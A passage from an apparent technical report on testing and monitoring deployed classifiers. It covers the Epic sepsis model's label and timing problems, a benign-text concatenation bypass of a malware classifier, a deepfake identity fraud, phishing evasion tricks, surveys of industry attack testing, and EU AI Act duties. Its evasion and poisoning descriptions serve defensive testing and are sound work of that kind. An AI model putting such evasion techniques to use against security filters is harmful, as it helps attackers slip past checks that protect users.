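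The pipeline can also limit how much of a training batch comes from any one source, though an attacker may spread files across many accounts. Another check is to train one model with the newest data and one without, then compare them on a trusted test set that live traffic can't change. If the new data make the filter much worse on any slice of that set, an analyst should examine the files responsible.

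A shadow test or canary, like a test set without the trigger, may not reveal a backdoor. If a pipeline learns from public traffic, analysts therefore need to inspect groups of new training files that share an unusual feature, even when every label looks correct.

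## Failures of deployed classifiers, and which check could have caught them

A large test before release is little help if it measures the wrong thing. This happened with a classifier that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn staff of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill.

### The Epic sepsis model

The model comes from Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to many US hospitals. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and the software alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

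Epic developed and validated the first version of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

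In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that a patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight such patients to find one case.

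Singh blamed the labels for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition. More test data with the same labels would therefore have produced the same favorable result.

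Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. That is true, but the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so there was one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

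### Predictions that came after the diagnosis

A later study examined when the model made its correct predictions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analysed 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospitals, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They calculated the results three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time:

| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
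|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Before any of these orders, the model's precision was about the same as that of random alerts.

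The model had probably learned to recognise doctors' suspicions. If the score rises after a doctor orders antibiotics, the prediction may be correct, but it comes too late to be useful because the doctor already suspects the illness. A check for training-serving skew would not catch this problem, because the order is available to the live model, unlike the complaint counts in the earlier example of leakage.

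Some of the fall in AUROC would be normal even for a model that ignored doctors' orders, because less information is available early in a stay. The study also overlaps in place and time with the 2021 evaluation, so it isn't independent confirmation. However, TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports similar evidence from elsewhere, a meta-analysis in which the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic noted that most of the studies covered its first-generation models.

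None of this measures how many patients the model harmed. A missed alert does no damage if the doctor has already started treatment, while false alarms take up staff time and lead staff to ignore later alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a major health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, though their workload also contributed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that nobody had to tell a central body when a faulty model led to poor care.

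The missing check was a shadow deployment at each hospital. It should have used labels that didn't depend on billing and counted only scores from before anyone suspected sepsis. Hospitals already had the data for this because the software stored the scores.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international standard, and let each hospital system train the model on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems:

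| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% recall | Precision at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than the new version at every site. The new version still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it no longer depends mainly on their orders.

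Each hospital needs its own test. With Emory's threshold of 37, for example, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

These results may still overstate the model's performance somewhat. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out encounters in which sepsis began before a count was available. Those encounters made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts were also live, which creates a feedback loop. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model's introduction, which suggests that this effect was small.

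By August 2025, four years after the critical evaluation, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for over five months without showing its scores to clinicians, before deciding whether to use it. The first version's users could have done the same. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used, so a single published figure means little unless the definition is also given.

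They also reported results by patient group. On the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and they were probably easy to tell apart from the sick ones, which raised the overall figure.

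Better discrimination doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. A preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports that 1.21% of patients died in hospital after one health system switched on Epic's alerts, compared with the 1.82% that a statistical model predicted without them. The study wasn't randomised, and it counted about 195 encounters a day before the switch but only about 111 a day afterwards, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the statistical model didn't capture.

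### Harmless text and a malware classifier

Unlike the sepsis model, CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to decide whether a program is malicious, failed when someone tried to fool it. It had done well in an unusually demanding test of drift. In *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), the testing company SE Labs exposed a version from early 2015 to threats from 2016, 2017 and 2018. Without updates, it was effective against threats that appeared an average of 25 months after the model. Cylance (2018) advertised this as protection against "threats which will not exist for years to come".

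But the testers used malware already in circulation and didn't alter it to get past this particular model. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber made such alterations. It found that adding text from a harmless program to a malicious file usually got the file past the classifier, even with the malicious part unchanged.

CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85% for the researchers' files and 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker with three suitable programs would have an 87.5% chance of getting at least one through if the results for different files were independent.

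The published accounts describe tests on known malware but no attacks on customers, so the harm is unknown. Cylance released a fix within three days. It added controls against tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing its findings without warning Cylance first.

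CERT expected the fix to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade detection. A team checking such a fix should therefore test it with many other pieces of harmless text, because blocking only the text the researchers used would show very little about whether similar attacks still work.

The missing check is a simple behavioural test, in which the team adds harmless content to known malware and counts how many files the classifier still catches. The test needs no gradients or other access to the model's internals. As with the earlier linear filter with negative weights, signs of harmlessness can outweigh clear signs of malice. CERT also advised developers to use attack toolkits such as CleverHans, but these would help with this weakness only if someone had added this kind of edit to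 them.

### A face-verification fraud in Spain

Video identity checks have to establish that the face matches the document, that the document is genuine, and that the camera is filming a real person. A good deepfake can pass the face match even if the matching software works as intended.

SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested a man accused of 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people. His alleged target was a company that issues digital certificates, which people in Spain can use for legally recognised signatures. Police say he used face-changing software, altered photographs and forged documents, with a lighting rig to imitate the documents' security features. The scheme failed when the software briefly stopped working and the camera showed his real face.

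The report doesn't state how many attempts succeeded, which tests the company had run, or how much of each decision was left to software. The case is therefore good evidence of how such attacks work, but we can infer little from it about how well the system resisted them.

The case does show why a success rate per attempt can mislead. If a system stops 95% of fake applications, someone who makes 38 independent attempts still has an 86% chance of passing at least once. A limit on attempts per identity would barely have slowed this suspect, who allegedly averaged 1.3 attempts for each person he impersonated. He also used a VPN to hide his connections, and more than 320 phone lines across 24 devices. Software that checked applications for a shared device, room or lighting would have had a better chance of linking them.

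Before release, testers could go through the whole process using face-changing software and forged documents, and count how often they pass. The tests should include several face-changing tools and skilled operators, because a system that catches only glitches will get worse at catching fraud as the software improves.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Neither the published malware bypass nor the Spanish fraud, as reported, relied on gradient calculations. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, argues that this is typical of real attacks. It draws partly on three studies of systems or contests outside the usual research setting.

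One paper describes how Facebook fights spam. Before a classifier examines a post's content, other layers check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and suspicious activity. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get a different response the next time. An attack that fools the content classifier in a laboratory may therefore be blocked before it reaches the deployed classifier.

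Another is the previously mentioned study of a commercial phishing detector. Among its 100 likely adversarial examples, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some attackers just left out the name or the logo. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

The last case is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed the fewest queries but didn't finish until day 42. The person who came third worked alone and finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Elapsed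 time is a rough measure too, since the winners waited to see how their rivals did. More worrying for a defender, a limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only one of the four teams.

Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems. Most (63%) used images, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

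The economic argument for simple attacks is persuasive. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious pattern for defenders to recognise, rather than optimising an adversarial example. Attackers who can already get through by blurring a logo have no reason to pay for a more sophisticated method.

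The evidence about what attackers do is weaker, because it comes from attacks that defenders noticed. The phishing study left out every page that the detector passed with high confidence, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages they studied. The Spanish suspect was noticed because of a glitch, and a fraudster with better software might not have been detected.

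This kind of selection can badly distort estimates of how common each type of attack is. Suppose attackers send 1,000 crudely altered pages and 1,000 carefully optimised ones, and analysts review 10% of the crude pages but only 1% of the optimised ones. They would see 100 crude pages and 10 optimised ones, and might conclude that 91% of attacks are crude when the true share is 50%.

An attack can also be hard to discover but easy to use. Skylight's researchers had to study how the product turned files into features before they found their method, but almost anyone could have used it afterward. A defender who plans only for unskilled attackers overlooks the possibility that a skilled one will publish or sell a method.

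Some attacks have also become cheaper since 2022. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues described earlier, AI agents broke some published defences for a few dollars per attempt. Those agents had the code and the model, which a spammer on Facebook doesn't have. Cheap automation therefore matters most for products that attackers can study on their own machines. CylancePROTECT was one of these, since SE Labs could run it without access to cloud services.

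When a classifier sits behind several other layers, a team will usually learn more by sending realistic attacks through the whole service than by running an elaborate gradient attack on the model alone. If attackers can get a copy of the model or a close substitute, the team needs both kinds of test.

Either way, testing should start with simple alterations. For the attachment filter, the team could list ten edits that attackers are known to use or could easily try, such as adding harmless text or placing a file inside an archive. Applying each edit to 500 malicious files takes 5,000 scans, a twentieth as many as the larger black-box test described earlier.

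As in other tests of robust recall, a file counts as missed if any edit gets it past the filter. Suppose the filter catches 475 of the 500 unaltered files, and each of ten edits gets a different 20 of those 475 through. Recall falls only from 95% to 91% when each edit is measured separately. But an attacker who can try all ten gets 200 more files through, which lowers recall to 55%.

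## What organisations test, and why attacks are often left out

None of the 28 items in Google's best-known checklist for machine-learning systems involves testing the model against an attacker. In the few studies of company practice, hardly any teams ran such tests on their own initiative. Most of these studies are small and several years old, so they are better evidence of why teams leave attacks out than of how many do.

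### The ML Test Score

Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, drew on Google's experience with systems such as ad-click prediction to write 28 tests, seven in each of four groups. A team earns half a point for a test that it runs by hand and documents, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so it can't exceed 7. Here is an illustrative result for the attachment filter:

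| Group | Two of the seven tests | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A schema describes the features; tests cover the code that creates them | 5.5 |
| Model | Quality is sufficient on important slices; a simpler model is no better | 4 |
| Infrastructure | New models go through a canary release; the team can roll back | 6 |
| Monitoring | Features match in training and service; live quality has not fallen | 2 |

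The filter scores 2, its lowest total, although its average is about 4.4. On Breck and colleagues' scale, a 2 means a first pass at the basics, while a score above 3 is appropriate for "mission-critical systems". Using the lowest total prevents a team from making up for poor monitoring with excellent data checks.

A few of the tests are close to security tests. One requires restricted access to the pipeline's data to protect privacy, and another compares incoming data with the schema. A team could also treat altered files as an important slice of the data, but the paper's examples of slices are countries, frequency of use and film genres. Breck and colleagues deliberately left out general software practices to focus on problems specific to machine learning. Evasion is one of these problems, and researchers had demonstrated it against spam filters 13 years before the paper.

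A filter could therefore get all 7 points for model tests and still be easy to evade. Adding an attack test as an eighth model test might not change much either. It could raise a filter's model total from 4 to 5 but would leave the overall score at 2, so a team that wanted a better score would work on monitoring first.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about 28 tests and found that none was used by more than 80% of the teams. One team created its features with a thousand-line file of untested code. Another realised during the interview that it couldn't tell if its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country. The check for training-serving skew was perhaps the most important test and one of the least used.

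Canary releases were much more common, usually because a team's release software made them easy. One team without such software found a canary release so painful that it never wanted to do another. Breck and colleagues also scored an imaginary system built on TFX, Google's pipeline platform, and found that following the standard recommendations was enough to make it "reasonably tested". Teams would probably adopt an attack test faster if it were a standard part of such a platform than if it were one more item on a list.

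### Other checklists and open-source projects

CRISP-ML(Q), a 2021 process model that adds quality assurance to each phase of a machine-learning project, includes a robustness check in its evaluation phase and lists deliberately manipulated inputs among the risks. The checks in Google Cloud's guide described earlier, such as data validation and comparison with the current model, don't include an attack. More recently, *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* lists attack toolkits such as Foolbox, SecML and CleverHans among the resources for testing a model before deployment, although CleverHans is no longer active.

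Public code offers some evidence of what developers test in practice. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024), a study of 300 Python deep-learning projects, cites earlier work in which about 65% of machine-learning projects used at least one testing library. This is a very weak measure of testing, because a project would meet it with a single test that its code reads file sizes correctly.

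*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) classifies developers' tests by 15 strategies, 17 tested properties and 13 types. Developers evidently test much more than accuracy, but these counts don't show how often they use each category. Public repositories are also a poor guide to attack testing in companies. A security company has good reasons not to publish the attacks it runs on its own malware filter, and many public projects never become a service that anyone would want to attack.

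### How many organisations test for attacks

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), researchers at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. They spoke to a developer and a security specialist at each one, though in some organisations the same person did both jobs. The paper's introduction states that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, but the results section reports that 22 lacked them and that three government organisations gave no usable answer. The accompanying table lists 22 organisations that didn't secure their systems and three that did.

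The introduction may have counted the three missing answers as "no", or confused the number of answers with the number of organisations that lacked tools. The share is 89% by the introduction's count, 88% of the organisations that answered and 79% of all 28, so the conclusion hardly changes. A more important difference is that the text is about having the right tools, while the table is about securing systems at all. Neither shows how many organisations had attacked their own models.

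We would expect these organisations to be better prepared than most. They had relatively mature machine-learning projects, 18 had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and finance. The study excluded start-ups.

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and asked directly about testing. Only one had proactively tested a model for its risk of attack, and none monitored a live model for attacks. The researchers recruited participants through a freelancing website and didn't mention security in the advertisement, which avoided attracting mainly people interested in it. But they aimed for a varied sample rather than a representative one. Even in a random sample, one person out of 21 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to 24%.

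Industry surveys have larger samples but vaguer questions, and several come from companies that sell security products. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* reports a HiddenLayer survey of 150 security and data-science leaders, from around 2024. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) covers a SandboxAQ survey of more than 100 security leaders. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) covers a Kiteworks survey of 225 people in ten industries. Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* gives a figure for developers and quality-assurance staff. The question in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) was about AI tools in general. "Red teaming" in the table means testers acting as attackers.

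| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks, education only | Has red-teamed its AI | 6% |
| HiddenLayer | Is planning and testing for attacks on AI models | 14% |
| SandboxAQ | Has done a full security assessment specific to AI | 28% |
| Data Centre Solutions | Uses red teaming | 33% |
| World Economic Forum | Has a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them | 64% |

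Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the survey questions. A company that only sends its suppliers a security questionnaire could truthfully answer "yes" to the World Economic Forum. The Forum's figure was 37% a year earlier, so companies seem to be paying more attention to AI security, but the increase is little evidence of more attack testing. The 6% figure for education may rest on one or two organisations, because only 22 or 23 of the 225 respondents would have worked in education if the ten industries were equally represented.

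HiddenLayer's 14% comes closest to showing whether companies attack their own models. That is 21 people, some of whom may only have been planning tests, and HiddenLayer sells security for AI models. None of the five results shows which attacks a company tried or whether failing a test could stop a release.

### Are the tools missing?

Free attack toolkits already existed when organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they lacked tools. Their paper names CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and proposes running such tools in the continuous-integration and delivery pipeline. Engineers already see other test results there, so they wouldn't have to learn an unfamiliar process. The idea of an automatic attack test in the release pipeline is at least six years old.

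Three years later, none of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of or used any ready-made defences against attacks on models. Many said they would look for one in the Python packages or cloud platforms they already used. One would start with Google Cloud because the model ran there. These teams are therefore unlikely to use a separate toolkit, the same pattern as with canary releases at Google.

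Companies also have too few tools that suit their data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI. About 53% had data with 10 to 1,000 features per record, far fewer than a typical photograph has. Attacks designed for images often don't suit such data, as with the payment records discussed earlier. About 38% relied on an expert in the data's subject, and a team may need the same expert to decide which changes an attacker could make.

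A company may also have a suitable tool but nobody who can use it. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), half of respondents named a lack of internal expertise as a top barrier to securing AI systems. Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits from this finding, but the interviews also support it.

### What practitioners know about attacks

Only five of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft study said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, the common libraries for building models, were already secure against such attacks. They were confusing bugs in a library with weaknesses in the models built with it. A few lines of harmless text can fool a malware filter even if the library used to build it has no bugs.

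Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew nothing about the subject, and some of the others misunderstood it. One participant's company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, so an attacker could have sent altered inputs as a customer. The participant saw little danger because they thought an adversarial example would require breaking into the company's internal systems.

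Another participant challenged colleagues to find an input that the model got wrong, offering "a treat if you can break the model". This is a good habit and might reveal an obvious weakness, but a few people guessing at awkward inputs can easily miss changes that an automated search would find.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. Of the 14 who reported what their companies' AI checklists covered, 13 listed performance, seven privacy, six security and four fairness. Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security, and could move from evasion to cryptographic keys in the same sentence.

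The same confusion makes the industry surveys harder to trust. A manager who reports a full AI security assessment may mean a test of the servers and passwords around the model. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants worked with security teams that ran this kind of test and never examined the model's answers.

Mink and colleagues trace the lack of knowledge about attacks to what employers and teachers require. Their participants mostly learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree demanded, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across the subject at university, and each could name a threat, but none could describe a specific defence for a model or its data. The only participant whose assigned work included considering attacks worked on defence intelligence and said his team saw them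 "all the time".

The likely effect of education is less clear. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, 40 of whom reported knowing of attacks on machine learning. These 40 said their organisations used an average of 3.5 out of seven security measures, compared with 2.7 for the rest. The paper gives two p-values for this difference, 0.0024 in the main text and 0.05 in the appendix, so the evidence may be only borderline.

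People in organisations that already take security seriously may also be more likely to study attacks, which would produce the same difference. Respondents could choose "security testing" as one of the measures, but the paper reports no separate figure for it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also links security education with concern about attacks, but it surveyed only 12 professionals.

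### Whose job it is

Knowing about attacks doesn't help much if nobody is responsible for acting on that knowledge. Only one of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants had a dedicated team for attacks on models. Others, when asked who should be responsible, named the security staff, the web developers or the company's owner, and one engineer said, "It's not my problem, actually."

Poisoning shows why this is risky. An attacker tampers with the data while one team is collecting it, the next team trains the model on it, and the damage appears in a service that a third team may run. Several data scientists in the study didn't know how their data had been gathered or whether anyone had protected it. Some still treated data as safe if it came from inside the company or from a client.

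Some teams at Google also assumed that others would catch ordinary faults. Several told Breck and colleagues that the larger service supplying their data would notice any errors, and others relied on the engineers whose system used their predictions. In the Microsoft study, 10 of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms". But a provider can't easily test for an attack that depends on how the customer uses the model's output.

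Mink and colleagues' participants also described short deadlines and high costs. The defence specialist estimated that proper protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and millions of dollars a year. An analyst who worked with a bank said the bank would not accept lower accuracy, because mistakes cost it money.

These are mainly objections to defences, which can make a model less accurate. A test takes staff time and computing but doesn't change the model. The bank could measure how easily an attacker can get past its model, compare the likely losses with the cost of a defence, and still decide against the defence. Without the test, it can't make that comparison because it doesn't know the likely losses.

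### Reasons not to test

Some teams leave attacks out of their tests because they don't expect any. In the survey of 139 practitioners, 49 explained why they considered evasion a minor threat or no threat to their work. The most common reasons were that an attacker couldn't reach the data (11 replies), that the attack didn't apply to the product (10) and that nobody would have a motive (7). All three can be good reasons. Mink and colleagues' participants included people who forecast sales and estimated property values, and several may have had no attacker to worry about.

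Other replies were less convincing. Five discussed the quality of the training data, which has nothing to do with inputs that an attacker alters after training. Respondents were asked only for a short explanation, so it is impossible to tell whether each had analysed the threat or thought of a reason while filling in the form.

Few respondents reported attacks of this kind. Although 24 of the 139 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows, only five of them described an attack on the machine learning itself. Of the other 19, nine gave unclear answers, six described data breaches and four mentioned other security problems, such as thieves using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

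Three of the five attacks were evasion and two were poisoning. In one evasion case, people adjusted their job applications to suit a screening system. The other two evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who feared that automation would replace them had delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

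The survey's 139 respondents gave five reports of attacks on models, which suggests that attacks were uncommon or that victims rarely noticed them. The survey can't distinguish between the two. A quarter of the respondents may have been academics without industry experience, which would lower the count. The answers cover only what people had seen by 2022.

The Microsoft interviews suggest that organisations also put evasion aside because they worried more about other attacks. When asked which attack would harm them most, 10 organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could pick only one.) One security analyst was more concerned about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

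### How many models outsiders can reach

The survey of 271 practitioners partly tests the claim that attackers can't reach a model. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, meaning access to the model itself and the ability to send it inputs. A larger share, 34.6%, gave outsiders the access needed for an evasion attack that doesn't require the model itself. About a quarter gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

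Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Respondents who allow outsiders this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
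| No answer | 19.1% | – |

They conclude that research concentrates on a range of query limits that is rare in practice, since most of the attacks need 100 to 1,000 queries and only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a service that allows 5,000 or has no limit. In total, about 24% of respondents let outsiders send at least 1,000 queries, which would be enough for 10 of the 11 attacks if those attacks worked on the kind of data these respondents use.

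These figures describe access, so they don't show how many of the models an attacker could fool. They may also understate how many an attacker could reach, because the survey grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with outsiders. The attacker with a mailbox behind the attachment filter, for example, is a client. Another 7.4% of respondents accepted inputs from outsiders without showing them any outputs, and those models could still be open to attacks prepared on a similar model.

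Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. But they recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online groups for people who work with AI, and most respondents' companies were based in Europe or North America. The answers date from April to July 2023, and companies that have since put their model behind a public chatbot or website might answer differently.

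Respondents' knowledge of security had no significant relationship with how much access they gave outsiders. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may determine the level of access instead. A company that sells access to its classifier has to let outsiders query it, however well its engineers understand the risk.

### Ranking the work by cost and risk

A team with limited money has to decide whether attack tests should come before other improvements. Auwal (2026), in *Operationalizing Cyber Attack Prediction*, proposes a formula for this, aimed at organisations that use machine learning to detect cyberattacks. Each problem gets a mark out of 10 for its impact, for the cost of fixing it and for the time a fix would take, and then

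priority = impact × (11 − (cost + time) / 2).

Auwal's own marks give this ranking:

| Problem | Impact | Cost | Time | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts can't see the reasons for a decision | 7 | 3 | 3 | 56 |
| Training data are out of date | 9 | 6 | 7 | 40.5 |
| Datasets cover too few kinds of attack | 8 | 7 | 6 | 36 |
| Privacy and ethics | 6 | 5 | 5 | 36 |
| Poor resistance to deliberate attack | 9 | 8 | 8 | 27 |

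Resistance to attack shares the highest mark for impact but ranks last because it is expensive and slow to improve. In the paper's abstract, however, it is one of the two highest priorities, which contradicts the table. The marks are one author's judgement, so the ranking is best read as an example of how cost can lower the priority of this work.

The score is also low because Auwal's estimate treats the work as a single project that includes adversarial training and continuous red teaming, both of which need specialists. A basic test is much cheaper. If a team scored a simple set of file edits 3 for cost and 3 for time, and kept the impact at 9, the priority would be 9 × (11 − 3) = 72, the highest in the table. An impact of 9 may be too high for a test that fixes nothing by itself, but even an impact of 7 would tie for first place.

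Auwal advises small organisations to postpone expensive robustness work and record their known blind spots, medium-sized ones to try attack tests on their most critical systems, and large ones to strengthen critical systems in stages. This advice makes sense for budgets, but size is a poor guide to risk. People try every day to evade the malware filter a ten-person company sells, while a multinational's sales forecast may never attract an attacker.

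A team deciding whether to test against attacks should start with the product's threat model. If it decides not to test, it should write down the fact behind that decision, such as "only our own scanners can send images to this model". If the company later lets customers upload their own images, someone will have a reason to reconsider.

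## What law and standards require before and after release

As of December 2026, the main European and US rules on testing classifiers set no minimum robust accuracy. Companies choose their own pass marks, and the rules differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company reviews that choice before release.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who tests, and when | Pass mark | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
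| EU AI Act, listed uses such as hiring | Starts on 2 December 2027 | The maker, before sale and in service | The maker sets it in advance | Usually the maker itself; authorities can investigate later |
| EU AI Act, regulated products such as medical devices | Starts on 2 August 2028 | The maker, before sale and in service | The maker sets it in advance | Often an outside assessment body |
| US change control plans for medical devices | In use, optional | The maker, before each planned update | The maker proposes it | The regulator, before it authorises the plan |
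| US guidance on bank models | In effect since 17 April 2026, not enforceable | The bank, usually before first use and then in service | The bank sets it | The bank's own reviewers |

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, puts most of its testing duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system, usually the company that develops it. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

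Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from misuse it could reasonably foresee. The provider must test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This prevents a provider from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, though a provider that expects poor results can still set a low mark at the start.

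Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Here "robustness" means tolerance of errors, faults and inconsistencies, while resistance to attack comes under cybersecurity. A provider could therefore report good robustness on blurred images without testing the system against attacks.

The cybersecurity part of Article 15 requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. It doesn't explicitly require an attack test, but the tests under Article 9 must show that the system meets the Act's other technical requirements, including those in Article 15. Without an attack test, a provider would therefore find it hard to justify a claim that its system resists evasion.

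Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, for as long as the system is in use, following a written monitoring plan. The Act doesn't specify a drift measure or an alert threshold, so a provider could choose the population stability index, even though it hardly changed when attackers evaded the attachment filter. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days.

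Several of the classifiers attackers target most fall outside these duties. The entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the entry on biometrics excludes systems that only verify people's claimed identities, as in the Spanish identity fraud. The attachment filter is probably outside too, because under the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Antivirus software sold in the EU will instead have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act, a digital product security law whose main duties start in December 2027.

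### When the duties start, and for whom

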